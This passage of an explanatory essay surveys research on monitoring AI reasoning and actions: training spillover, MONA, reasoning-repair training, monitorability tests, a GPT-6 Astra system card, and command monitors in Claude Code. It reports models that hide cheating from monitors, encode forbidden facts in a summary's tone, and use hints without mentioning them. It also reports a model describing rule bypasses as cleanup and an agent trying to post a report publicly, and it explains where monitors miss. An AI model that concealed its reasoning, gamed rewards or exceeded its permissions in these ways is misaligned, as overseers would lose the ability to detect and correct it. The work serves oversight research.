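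Redwood Research, which reviewed an early draft, mostly agreed. Its reviewer wrote that the evidence removed about 80 per cent of the extra concern the news had caused. The remaining concern was about effects too rare for these measurements to detect. If the model mentioned a wish for power in 0.1 per cent of the affected trajectories, and the grader marked it down only there, that would be 0.1 per cent of 1.5 per cent, or 15 trajectories in a million. (The review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently through an arithmetic slip.) Even so few penalties might teach the model to stop mentioning the wish, because frontier companies run so much reinforcement learning that a tiny share of it may exceed the total in most published experiments.

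OpenAI responded with its own experiments, nearly all of which put pressure on the reasoning in more samples than the accidents had affected. The pressure did not change the properties OpenAI measured, such as how confident the reasoning sounded. Redwood's reviewer found this convincing for those properties, but pointed out that rare remarks about misaligned goals might disappear much sooner. He estimated a chance of perhaps 3 per cent that the accident had suppressed such remarks or something similarly worrying.

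In Redwood's example, a monitor would lose more information about motives than about plans. The reasoning would probably still show when the model was attempting a damaging action, because the training had not discouraged the model from writing about actions. But the developers would lose an early sign that the model had a dangerous goal. Later models could also have this problem, since companies train some new models partly on text written by older ones.

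### Separating the reasoning, or training less

If spillover happens because the same weights write the reasoning and the answer, designers could use two networks. One would reason and be rewarded only for whether the task succeeded. The other would turn the result into an answer and be rewarded for style and politeness as well. Pressure to sound reassuring would then change only the second network's weights. This would take more memory and engineering, and the two networks might perform worse than one. The first network would also still be rewarded for task success, so it could learn to omit any reasoning it didn't need to write down.

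A version that needs fewer computing resources keeps one network and applies each part of the score only to the tokens it concerns. Anwar and colleagues do this in their repair method, where one part of the score adjusts the model through its reasoning tokens and another through its answer tokens. The separation is incomplete because both adjustments change the same weights.

Developers could also do less reinforcement learning. This would keep the model closer to pretraining, where the natural-language prior comes from, but today's reasoning models owe much of their ability to reinforcement learning. The benefit at present is also unclear, because OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found that reinforcement learning at current frontier scales does not appear to reduce monitorability meaningfully. That result is an average, and on some tasks that the models could do with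 little reasoning, the chains of thought became shorter during training and monitorability fell.

Some results suggest that more training makes models less able to disguise their reasoning. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* describes a study in which researchers told models to follow rules in their reasoning, such as answering a genetics question without the word "chromosome". Most models succeeded less than 10 per cent of the time, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers made them more than ten times worse. A model that cannot avoid one word on request would probably struggle to disguise a long plan. But the study tested whether models can change their reasoning when asked, and training can change what a model writes even if the model lacks that skill. The invoice agent does not have to decide to hide anything, because training reinforces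 whatever wording earns rewards.

### Rewarding only steps that an overseer approves

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) changes where a model's long-term planning comes from. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an early action earns credit for all the rewards that follow, so a model can learn a plan that works for reasons no person understands. Its method, *Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, gives each action credit only for its immediate reward and for an overseer's judgement of how useful it will be later. The overseer judges without seeing what the action leads to.

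In symbols, rᵢ is the reward at step *i*, γ is a number up to 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards, and Aᵢ is the overseer's approval. The two methods choose actions to maximise:

Ordinary reinforcement learning: rᵢ + γrᵢ₊₁ + γ²rᵢ₊₂ + …
MONA: rᵢ + Aᵢ

Researchers at Google DeepMind tried this on a two-step programming task. The model first wrote ten test cases for a program described in words. Another language model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how well they covered the problem. The first model then wrote the program, and its score depended on how many of its own tests the program passed.

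Suppose the request is for a program that says whether a number is prime. The model can write ten correct tests that all use numbers such as 4, 6 and 8, where the answer is "no". A program that always prints "no" will pass every one. With invented scores and γ set to 1, the credit for the first step would be:

| Tests | Score for tests | Score for program | Credit under ordinary training | Credit under MONA |
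|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied numbers | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| Only numbers that are not prime | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

Ordinary training favours the easy tests because they make the second step easier. Under MONA, both sets of tests receive the same reward, so the model gains nothing by setting up the cheat.

Over ten runs with each method, models given ordinary training learned to write easy tests and scored well on them, but their programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. The MONA models had lower scores but wrote better programs. Both methods used the same scoring, and no one had to detect the cheating. The setting was artificial, though. The researchers used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a fairly small model, and told it to act as a bad programmer so that training had something to improve.

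They also tested the readout directly. A model had to summarise a case without mentioning a certain fact, then make a decision from the summary alone. Ordinary training taught the model to convey the forbidden fact through the summary's tone, which a monitor did not flag. Training with MONA did not teach it to do this. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty, so that mentioning the fact earned a reward, but the model still hid it. They suspect that the model was already reluctant to mention the fact before training. The penalty cannot have caused the hiding in that run, so the incentive to convey the fact covertly must have come from the reward for good decisions.

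MONA makes a plan more readable only in that training favours steps whose purpose an overseer can see beforehand. The model can still gain by making a bad step look good, or by cheating within one step, for example by writing a program that recognises the test cases and prints the expected answers. Developers therefore have to keep each step small enough to judge and keep the approval independent of results. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the decisions that a fixed copy of a model made from the summary, the hidden signals came back.

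MONA will also miss good plans that people don't understand. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol with the help of a move that experts first took for a blunder. An overseer would probably not have approved it. Designers can compromise by letting training look a few steps ahead. In a simple grid game, this improved performance but made cheating more common. Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend MONA for current systems, where they think closer monitoring is usually enough. They would consider it where developers cannot tolerate even rare hidden failures. They compare training against a weak monitor to using a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria alive.

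### Repairing a damaged readout

Anwar and colleagues propose a further stage of training that makes reasoning more informative. For each prompt, the model writes several chains of thought, each followed by an answer. A chain earns a high reward if its own answer is much more likely after that chain than after the others. In symbols, for chain zᵢ and answer oᵢ to prompt x:

reward = (1 / length of oᵢ) × [log P(oᵢ | x, zᵢ) − log (average of P(oᵢ | x, zₖ) over all sampled chains zₖ)]

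For example, the invoice agent writes four chains about the same bill, and the probability of the answer "pay" after each is 0.9, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, for an average of 0.45. If the agent pays after the first chain, the reward is log(0.9 / 0.45), or about 0.69. If "pay" were equally likely after all four, the reward would be zero, because reading the chain would not help predict the decision. A second part of the score penalizes changes in which answers follow a given chain, so the model gains less reward by giving ordinary words a private meaning.

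They applied the method to the model that hid its cheating:

| | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that cheat | 86.3% | 26.6% |
| Answers that really work | 11.2% | 48.6% |
| Cheats that the monitor catches | 1.4% | 37.4% |
| Honest answers that it wrongly flags | 2.9% | 3.9% |

Undetected cheats fell from about 85 per cent of all answers to about 17 per cent. Most of the drop came from the model cheating less, which the researchers had not directly trained it to do. The monitor still missed more than 60 per cent of the remaining cheats. On the model with shortened reasoning, the repair recovered 56.3 per cent of the monitorability lost on science questions while keeping 80.2 per cent of the savings in length. On competition mathematics, it recovered only 23.6 per cent of the loss.

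The method doesn't use any monitor's verdicts, so it doesn't directly train the model to evade one. But it does put training pressure on the reasoning, and Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that no training objective can guarantee that a model won't learn to manipulate what it writes. They found no meaningful increase in the model's ability to control its reasoning on request, which is reassuring but only covers the instructions that someone thought to test. A developer who used this method would still need another tool to check the result.

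### What developers do when the alarm sounds

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, doubt that people would use good instruments well. In the book's online supplement, they imagine that researchers have built an alarm that detects some of an AI's deceptive thoughts. They expect that engineers would retrain the AI until the alarm stopped going off, rather than stop, and think this would mostly teach the AI to hide its thoughts better.

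They think these thoughts arise because an AI with preferences different from its operators' would get more of what it wants by subverting them. The abilities that let it notice useful opportunities in other work would let it notice this one too, so training could not remove the thought as if it were a bad habit. They add that an alarm would not show engineers how to build an AI that wants the right things. An engineer who cannot find the parts of a network that make it invent facts is even less likely to find the parts that make it deceive.

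The part about retraining fits the experiments with penalised reasoning. But developers can also use an alarm to find the cause of a problem. When the invoice agent writes that it is splitting payments to avoid approval, the developers could change the task so that a split payment earns no reward. That would remove the incentive for this cheat whether or not the agent wrote about it, and no score would depend on the reasoning. Anthropic's researchers did something similar when they traced a model's odd replies in Russian to faulty training examples. This approach works when people can find and correct the fault. It is much weaker against a general aim with no known source, which is the case Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind.

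Developers also sometimes stop training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company has paused internal training and held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Whether such a pause answers the objection depends on what the company changes before it resumes training.

### Gauges reserved for testing

Developers can train with some of the instruments that read a model's motives and plans, and protect others by using them only to check the finished model. Training could still make a reserved instrument less accurate by accident, but it would not directly reward the model for misleading that instrument.

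Passing a reserved gauge is also weaker evidence of safety if developers keep trying until a model passes. Suppose a gauge catches 90 per cent of models with a dangerous hidden aim and never flags a safe one, and the developers discard each flagged model and train a new one from scratch. If one training run in ten produces a dangerous model, only about 1.1 per cent of the models that pass will be dangerous. If nine runs in ten do, the figure is 47 per cent. Someone who shares Yudkowsky and Soares's view of how often training goes wrong should therefore not be very reassured by a pass after several failures. The calculation would not apply if the developers only adjusted the flagged model until it passed, because they might remove the sign of the dangerous aim but leave the aim in place.

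Developers who reserve a readout for testing must keep its readings out of the reward, the graders' inputs, and any text used to train later models. The team that tunes the training should not see detailed results, or it may start choosing settings that improve them. The developers should also decide before the test what they will do if the readout shows a problem, because by the time they see the result they will have spent a great deal on the model and will want a reason to release it. Every reading that influences a training decision makes the readout less independent of training, so someone has to keep a record of these readings.

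The companies already do parts of this. OpenAI says it evaluates monitorability during training and before deployment, and it has the program that scans for reasoning exposed to graders. Outsiders are starting to check as well. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the safety organisation Apollo Research agreed in November 2026 to spend four months inside OpenAI. It will assess, among other claims, the claim that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers. For this it will get saved versions of models from different points in training and records of how OpenAI intervened. Without those records, an assessor who saw that warnings had stopped could not tell whether the developers had fixed the problem or trained the model until it no longer triggered them.

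## Testing whether the readout is accurate

Researchers cannot check a readout of an AI's motives against the true motives, because there is no independent record of them. They instead test the readout on facts they can establish in some other way, such as whether a hint in a question changed the AI's answer. A monitor tries to infer the fact from the chain of thought, and the researchers count how often it is right.

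The most widely used tests of this kind come from *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan et al., OpenAI, December 2025) and fall into three types.

### Intervention, process and outcome tests

An *intervention* test changes something in the prompt and asks the monitor whether the change influenced the answer. Suppose researchers ask a model the same multiple-choice question 100 times, and it picks B 20 times. They then add "I think the answer is B" and ask another 100 times, and it picks B 80 times. Some of those 80 answers would have been B anyway, but the hint must account for at least 60 of them. If p₁ is the probability of the hinted answer with the hint and p₀ the probability without it, the smallest share that the hint can explain is:

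R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁ = (0.8 − 0.2) / 0.8 = 0.75

The monitor now reads the reasoning behind the 80 answers and reports the hint's influence in 45 of them, or 56 per cent. It should have reported it in at least 75 per cent, so its sensitivity is 0.56 / 0.75, or about 0.75. Any result above 1 counts as 1. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) point out in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* that epidemiologists use the same fraction to estimate how many cases of a disease an exposure caused. As in epidemiology, the calculation doesn't identify the individual cases, so it can show that a model's reasoning often omits a hint but not that a particular chain did.

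A *process* test measures how well the monitor can recover the steps a model took. Researchers choose problems with very few valid solutions, so that a correct answer shows roughly how the model reached it. Suppose a model can solve a mathematics problem only by using two particular theorems, and it solves the problem 50 times, for a total of 100 theorem uses. If the monitor correctly identifies 84 of them, its sensitivity is 0.84. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) reports only sensitivity for these tests. A knowledgeable monitor might guess the theorems from the problem itself, so researchers also need to know how well it does when it can't see the model's reasoning.

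An *outcome-property* test asks the monitor to predict something about the output that researchers can check separately. For example, a model writes 200 programs, and hidden tests show that 40 of them cheat:

| | Monitor raises an alarm | Monitor raises no alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 40 programs that cheat | 30 | 10 |
| 160 honest programs | 8 | 152 |

The monitor's sensitivity is 30/40, or 0.75, and its specificity, the share of honest programs it does not flag, is 152/160, or 0.95. OpenAI multiplies the two into a score called g-mean², here about 0.71. A monitor that flagged no programs would classify 80 per cent of them correctly, but it would score 0, as would a monitor that flagged every program.

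Specificity is harder to establish in intervention tests. A hint may influence a model's reasoning even when the model chooses a different answer, so a monitor that reports the hint's influence might be right. Bürger and colleagues therefore leave specificity out. They acknowledge that without it, a model could get a perfect score by describing every fact in the prompt as an influence.

Random variation can also distort the results. If researchers ask a question only ten times with the hint and ten times without it, a hint with no effect may seem to have one, and a model that ignored the hint would then appear to have concealed its influence. To prevent this, researchers use one batch of answers to select the questions where the hint matters and a fresh batch to calculate the score. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes this method and gives results from OpenAI's tests for another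 developer's model.

### Hints that models use without mentioning them

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic used intervention tests to check whether reasoning models mention the hints they use. Some hints were plain statements, such as "A Stanford professor indicates the answer is (A)". Others put the answer in a question's metadata or in a short program that appeared to grade responses. The models often switched to the hinted answer without mentioning the hint in their reasoning.

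Models differ widely in this respect. *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity* reports scores on the professor hint of 81.7 per cent for the reasoning model QwQ 32B and 43.9 per cent for Qwen 2.5 72B, which was not trained to reason at length. It also found that models kept their original correct answer despite a misleading hint in 67 to 76 per cent of cases, and that many did not mention the hint in those cases either.

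*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects to calling such reasoning unfaithful, because a network does many things at once and no step-by-step account in words can include them all. A chain that omits the hint may therefore be incomplete rather than false. This is a fair point about faithfulness, but a monitor may need the information that was omitted. An auditor who wants to know whether the invoice agent paid a supplier because of a threat can't find out from a chain that leaves out the threat, even if the rest of it is accurate.

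### METR's harder clues

METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier AI models, suspected that Anthropic's hints were too easy, because a model can take in "the answer is A" during a single forward pass without needing to write about it. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), METR repeated the experiment with 131 clues of varying difficulty. One gave the answer as the number of characters in a Latin phrase plus 4,002. Another required the model to solve a puzzle about a donkey eating pasta and then add four.

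The researchers first measured how well each model could work out each clue without writing anything. If the model gave the right answer a probability of 1 per cent or less, they classed the clue as requiring a chain of thought. They then attached the clues to hard mathematics problems that the model had failed in all ten attempts. The answers were whole numbers, which the model was very unlikely to guess, so a correct answer almost certainly came from the clue.

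METR judged the reasoning by two standards. The strict one required the model to acknowledge that it had used a clue, and models often failed this even on difficult clues. The looser one also accepted reasoning that showed every major step. For example, if the clue was "7 + 8 * 2", a model might write that it had dreamed of multiplying 8 by 2, then add 7 and answer 23. This fails the strict standard because it misrepresents where the sum came from, but passes the looser one because a reader can follow the calculation. Among 21,272 runs with clues that required a chain of thought, METR found only three that plausibly failed the looser standard.

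METR also built a detector that was given the problem, the reasoning and the answer, but not the clue. It flagged 99.3 per cent of the runs that used a clue and correctly passed 96.2 per cent of those that did not. The test conditions were somewhat artificial. Claude 3.7 Sonnet normally ignored many of the clues more than 85 per cent of the time, so METR wrote an unusual prompt to make the models use them, which may also have made them mention the clues more often.

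Anthropic's and METR's results are compatible because they mostly concern different things. Anthropic tested whether models mention an influence that they can use without writing about it, which depends on what Korbak and colleagues call propensity. METR's hard clues forced the models to reason in writing, which Korbak and colleagues call necessity. This difference does not explain why METR's detector also caught about 99 per cent of the runs with the easiest clues. It probably caught them because the models could not solve the problems, so their written mathematics did not lead to the answers they gave.

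### Text compared with latent reasoning

Ferreira and colleagues found evidence for this explanation in their August 2026 comparison of text and latent reasoning. They asked each question both with and without a hint that gave the correct answer. They counted a model as relying on the hint if it gave that answer with the hint and a different one without it. Because the hint was always correct, a monitor could not detect reliance just by looking for wrong answers.

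When a text-reasoning model relied on the hint in mathematics questions, its answer contradicted its last written calculation 79 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent when it did not. Signs of this kind were less common in common-sense questions, where the reasoning failed to mention the chosen option 26 per cent of the time when the model relied on the hint and 7 per cent when it did not. It is easier to write a plausible case for a common-sense answer than a valid calculation that reaches the wrong number.

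The table shows how well several monitors detected reliance on the hint. The score is the probability that a monitor gives a higher suspicion rating to a random case where the model relied on the hint than to a random case where it did not, so guessing scores 0.5. The latent model is CODI, which learned to imitate a text-reasoning version of itself. For each task, the first figure is for the dataset used in training and the second is for a new one.

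| Model and monitor | Mathematics | Common-sense questions |
|---|---|---|
| Text reasoning, monitor reads the text | 0.92, then 0.89 | 0.68, then 0.64 |
| Text reasoning, probe reads activations | 0.91, then 0.91 | 0.81, then 0.76 |
| Latent reasoning, monitor reads a translation into words | 0.89, then 0.83 | 0.77, then 0.63 |
| Latent reasoning, probe reads activations | 0.90, then 0.87 | 0.91, then 0.74 |

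In this setting, latent reasoning did not make hint use much harder to detect on familiar questions, but the monitors for latent models were less reliable on new common-sense questions. For a second latent design, SIM-CoT, the probe's score on the new questions fell to 0.53, barely better than guessing. Ferreira and colleagues also had to train these small models to rely on hints, because some did not at first. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about large models that reason at length, where a switch to latent reasoning would deprive a monitor of far more text.

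### Influences missing from necessary reasoning

Bürger and colleagues tested whether monitors can trust the reasoning whenever a model needs it to reach the answer, as METR's results might suggest. They gave Qwen3-8B, a model with eight billion weights, a patient's details and had it choose among ten thyroid conditions. They removed one detail at a time, such as the patient's sex, and compared how often the model chose the correct condition with and without it. For their main result, they kept only cases where the model had less than a 1 per cent chance of giving that answer without a chain of thought.

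The patient's sex influenced at least 19 per cent of the correct answers, and a field called "query on thyroxine" influenced at least 24 per cent. The written reasoning almost never included either as a reason for the diagnosis. The model could not reach the diagnosis without writing, so it could not have chosen the diagnosis first and rationalised it afterwards.

One possible explanation is that the model needed text for other steps, such as converting laboratory values, and took the patient's sex into account at the end in a single forward pass. To test this, the researchers took reasoning written without the detail and added the detail at the point where the model had settled on its answer. Adding the patient's sex this way produced only about 7 per cent of its full effect, and adding the thyroxine field produced about 14 per cent. Most of the influence must therefore have come through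 the written reasoning, perhaps by shifting many small judgements that each looked ordinary.

Bürger and colleagues propose asking how much consecutive work a model has to do on the fact a monitor is looking for, and they expect monitoring to become reliable when that amount is large enough. METR's donkey puzzle probably requires enough work, because a model has to spend several sentences solving it. The patient's sex does not, and a motive may not either. An invoice agent that steers away from complaints could give slightly more weight to a supplier's excuses at every step without ever writing a sentence about complaints. The evidence for this kind of failure comes from harmless tasks and models with at most 31 billion weights, so researchers still need to test whether it occurs with dangerous behaviour in larger models.

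### Hidden meaning in the wording

A chain of thought could also mislead a monitor through its wording or formatting. For example, a model might use a numbered list for "yes" and bullet points for "no", then later read the answer back from the formatting. Fabien Roger tested for this in Anthropic's *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?* (2025).

He took 10,000 correct solutions to mathematics problems from an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and had another model reword them in a standard style. He then trained one copy of the base model, which had only been pretrained, on the original solutions and another on the reworded ones. If the original wording had carried hidden steps, the second copy should have learned to reason less effectively, but the two copies did about equally well on a standard mathematics test. Copies trained to write no reasoning, or just to count to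 3,000 before answering, did poorly, so the content of the reasoning was useful.

This is good evidence against an important hidden code in that model's mathematical reasoning. It is less conclusive for other models and tasks, and rewording might leave part of a code intact. Small models also did worse when Roger had the solutions reworded in separate pieces, though he thinks the less consistent style may be the reason. The test cannot detect omissions, because a reworded chain of thought leaves out whatever the original left out.

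### GPT-6 Astra's lower scores

OpenAI ran all three types of test on GPT-6 Astra and published the results in *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol served as the monitor and also as the main point of comparison. OpenAI varied what the monitor could see:

| What the monitor saw | Astra's score compared with GPT-5.6 Sol's |
|---|---|
| Prompt and chain of thought | Lower at most lengths of reasoning; the gap narrows as chains get longer |
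| Prompt, actions and final output | Consistently higher |
| Everything | Significantly lower at most lengths |

OpenAI calls the fall in chain-of-thought monitorability "substantial". It plots the scores against reasoning length instead of giving a single figure, and the size of the fall depends heavily on that length. At the medium reasoning setting, Astra scored lower on almost every test, largely because its chains were much shorter and more often almost empty. On several tests, the gap mostly disappeared when OpenAI compared longer chains of similar length.

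Two tests still showed a gap in long chains. In one, about a patient's opinion on a health question, the added information shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning justified them on apparently independent grounds. This resembles the omissions in the thyroid experiment. Astra's final answers mentioned the added information more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's, so a monitor that read only the reasoning would have missed evidence in the final answers.

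Some differences between Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol came from the tests themselves. On programming tasks that a model could complete only by breaking a rule, Astra tended to describe its workaround as ordinary code cleanup, while GPT-5.6 Sol more openly described it as bypassing the rule. OpenAI does not regard this as clear evidence of deliberate concealment. On another test, Astra scored higher with a monitor that saw only the models' actions, mainly because the monitor missed two of GPT-5.6 Sol's cases.

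OpenAI also measured how well the models could follow instructions about the form of their reasoning, such as alternating upper- and lower-case letters. In chains of reasoning 750 to 1,250 tokens long, Astra succeeded 60.9 per cent of the time, compared with 16.1 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7 per cent for GPT-5.5 Thinking. This ability grew in Astra during reinforcement learning, whereas it had shrunk in earlier models, so results from older models offer little reassurance about the newest ones. OpenAI found that Astra could sometimes evade monitors when instructed to, but saw no sign that it could hide the reasoning needed for a task inside unrelated text.

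The cause of these changes is uncertain. OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct training pressure on the reasoning. It is also quite confident that Astra's architecture does not explain the greater control. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang, 2026) found no evidence that looped models are systematically harder to monitor than ordinary ones of similar size or depth. The greater control did coincide with an increase in what Astra can do without writing. The UK's AI Security Institute suggested that the tasks it can complete that way may be about ten times longer than before.

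OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) notes that the evidence of evasion comes largely from tests in which researchers told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. Both points are relevant to the risk of releasing Astra, but Astra scored lower with both monitors that read its chain of thought, in tests where nobody had told it to hide anything. Less informative reasoning also makes good behaviour in tests harder to interpret, because researchers rely partly on the reasoning to tell whether a model recognised that it was being tested.

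### Motives that nobody planted

An intervention test relies on removing the hint and seeing what changes. Researchers can't do this with a motive that ordinary training has built into a model's weights, because the motive is present in every run and they don't know where in the weights it is.

Suppose auditors delete a supplier's threat to complain from the invoice agent's emails, and the agent now pays the supplier in 20 of 100 runs instead of 80. The auditors now know that the threat affected the agent's decisions, and they can score a monitor on whether it infers this from the agent's reasoning. But they still don't know why the threat had this effect. The agent might be trying to avoid complaints, or it might treat the threat as a sign that the supplier is genuine. If the monitor reports the first motive, the auditors have no independent answer to check this against.

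Training a known objective into a model, as Marks and colleagues did, provides such an answer, but only for an objective that someone chose and taught. Every score in these tests has the same limit. A monitor that catches 99.3 per cent of clue use could miss every case of a motive that the model never needs to write about, and running more clue tests would not reveal this.

Low scores are therefore more informative than high ones. A monitor that misses the influence of a patient's sex has a blind spot, whereas a high score applies only to facts like the ones tested. Bürger and colleagues suggest defining that limit more precisely by measuring how much written reasoning a dangerous behaviour requires, then relying only on tests that require a similar amount. METR's results would then count as evidence that a monitor could notice an invoice fraud that takes months of bookkeeping, but not a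 preference that changes the outcome of a single approval decision.

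## Judging the plan in time to stop it

Even if a readout showed an AI's plans perfectly, someone would still have to decide which plans to stop before the AI carried them out. A monitor can correctly read that an agent is about to delete some files and still misjudge whether the user wants them deleted.

### When harmful plans are rare

Suppose a company's agents take 10 million actions a day, of which 10 are harmful. Its monitor catches 99 per cent of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the harmless ones, a far lower false-alarm rate than METR's clue detector had.

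| | Monitor raises an alarm | Monitor raises no alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful actions | 9.9 | 0.1 |
| 9,999,990 harmless actions | about 10,000 | about 9,990,000 |

Only about one alarm in 1,000 is true. In symbols, if *h* is the share of actions that are harmful, *s* the share of those that the monitor catches, and *f* the share of harmless actions that it flags, then:

share of alarms that are true = sh / (sh + f(1 − h))

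Because *h* is one in a million here, reducing *f* helps far more than raising *s*. A monitor that caught every harmful action would add one true alarm every ten days. For half the alarms to be true, false alarms would have to fall from 10,000 a day to about 10, or one for every million harmless actions.

A second monitor could recheck each alarm. If it had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently, the pair would wrongly flag one harmless action in a million and still catch 98 per cent of the harmful ones. But their mistakes would probably overlap, because a harmless action that looks suspicious to one monitor will often look suspicious to another.

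Whether to act on a doubtful alarm depends on the stakes. If an alarm has probability *p* of being true, stopping the action is worthwhile when *p* × (harm prevented) exceeds (1 − *p*) × (harm done by stopping a harmless action). With one true alarm in 1,000, the first harm must be about 1,000 times the second. If delaying a legitimate payment costs £5, the company should hold any flagged payment on which fraud would cost it more than about £5,000. It could not shut down all its agents at every alarm, because there would be about seven alarms a minute.

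### Having a second model check each command

Anthropic runs a monitor of this kind on its programming agent, Claude Code. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, fixed rules let through low-risk actions such as reading a file. For other actions, another model reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed commands. It first outputs a single yes-or-no token, and leans towards blocking. If it flags a command, it writes out its reasoning before making a final decision.

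| | Harmless actions wrongly blocked | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Quick answer only | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Quick answer, then written reasoning | 0.4% | 17% |

The written reasoning removed about 95 per cent of the false alarms but let through more of the dangerous actions. Anthropic tested the monitor on only 52 real dangerous actions, so the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9 and 30 per cent. In most of the misses it examined, the monitor had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, it might treat a request to tidy up a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's history.

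At 10 million actions a day, a false-alarm rate of 0.4 per cent would mean 40,000 wrongly blocked actions. Anthropic makes false alarms tolerable by limiting the disruption each one causes. The agent receives the reason for the block and looks for a safer way to do the task, and a person must step in only after three blocks in a row or 20 in one session. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) lists some serious mistakes that the monitor prevented inside the company. In one case, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead.

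Anthropic removes the agent's prose, including its reasoning, from what this monitor reads, so that the prose cannot sway the monitor toward approving a command. When the company tested a version that included the prose and the results of earlier commands, the monitor did worse. Anthropic regards chain-of-thought monitoring as a complement to this monitor, since written reasoning may reveal a harmful aim behind a command that looks innocent.

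### Reading at human speed

If a model writes 100 tokens a second and a careful person reads five, ten minutes of the model's writing takes more than three hours to read. An agent that waited for its reader after every step would work at about one twenty-first of its normal speed. If it didn't wait, it would need 20 people reading at once, and none of them would have time to think about what they had read.

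People also stop paying attention. In a study that Anthropic commissioned, 1,053 paid testers used Claude Code and approved or refused its commands. At one point in each session, the software showed them a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it, while Anthropic's monitor blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. Testers refused about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result, and the testers had less reason to be careful than people working on their own projects. But real users also approve 97 per cent of permission requests, which suggests that many click without reading.

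The same users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude presents for approval. Anthropic does not report how many of the rejected plans were dangerous, and users may have rejected most of them for ordinary reasons, such as a poor design. Still, reviewing one plan with 20 steps requires fewer decisions than reviewing 20 separate commands. Software would then have to check that each command matched the approved plan.

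### Approval, sampling and automatic reading

The table compares three ways for the company to check its 10 million daily actions, assuming that one action in 100 is irreversible and that a person needs two minutes to judge an action.

| Method | Actions that people read each day | Eight-hour shifts needed | Delay | Harmful actions that people see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person approves every irreversible action | 100,000 | about 420 | Two minutes or more for each | All the irreversible ones, beforehand |
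| People read one action in 1,000 afterwards | 10,000 | about 42 | None | One every 100 days, too late to stop it |
| A model reads every action and people check its alarms | about 10,000 | about 42 | Seconds for most actions, minutes for flagged ones | 9.9 a day, beforehand |

Sampling is almost useless for stopping rare harmful actions, but it is a good way to measure common faults. A fault that affected 1 per cent of actions would appear in about 100 of the 10,000 samples. Sampling also lets people check which actions the monitor has allowed.

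Approval works only if someone can recognise which actions are irreversible. Sending money out of the company clearly is. Changing a supplier's bank details looks reversible because a clerk can change them back, but that only helps if the clerk does so before the next payment goes out.

Automatic reading adds little to the cost of running the agent. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* says it may slightly affect cost and delay. Most of the expense in the table is for people to check alarms, only one in 1,000 of which is real. If these people recognised danger no better than Anthropic's testers, they would stop only one or two harmful actions a day. Full-time reviewers might do better, though they would also see many more false alarms.

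The company could combine the methods by having the monitor block flagged actions that are reversible and let the agent try another way, while a person reviews only the flagged actions that are irreversible. If the false alarms were spread evenly over all actions, the person would have about 100 of them to read each day, which would take a little over three hours. Anthropic recommends something similar. It made automatic checking the default for most individual users but still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves.

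### Plans that people can read but not understand

A reviewer with plenty of time may still approve a harmful plan. Suppose the invoice agent proposes 300 changes to the company's supplier records, merging duplicates, correcting addresses and moving some suppliers to different departments' budgets. The reviewer understands each change. But together the changes send all of one contractor's bills to a department whose manager is on leave and whose deputy can approve up to £50,000 without a second signature. To notice this, the reviewer would have to work out how the 300 changes interact with the company's approval rules and holiday calendar.

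Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, analyse a more extreme version of this problem. They wrote the report at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation that works on making AI systems safe. In their main example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. It chooses what to do as follows:

1. A planning program proposes a sequence of actions for the machinery.
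2. A trained network, the *predictor*, predicts what the vault's camera will show if the AI takes those actions.
3. People judge whether the predicted video looks good. In practice, another network learns to imitate their judgements.
4. The AI carries out the sequence with the best score.

Many of the sequences are too complicated for people to follow, but anyone can see whether the diamond is in the video. The danger is that the search will find a sequence that lets a thief take the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera, so that the video would still show a diamond. To predict that video correctly, the predictor must in some sense have represented the tampering, since otherwise it would have predicted an empty pedestal. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK) is the problem of getting the network to report such facts.

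More cameras might help, but Christiano and colleagues do not want to rely on them, because the AI would still be searching for plans that fool the sensors, and a capable enough AI might fool all of them.

### Two ways to answer the same questions

ARC's first idea is to train an extra part of the network, the *reporter*, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People would train it on simple cases where they are certain of the answer, hoping it would also answer correctly in difficult cases.

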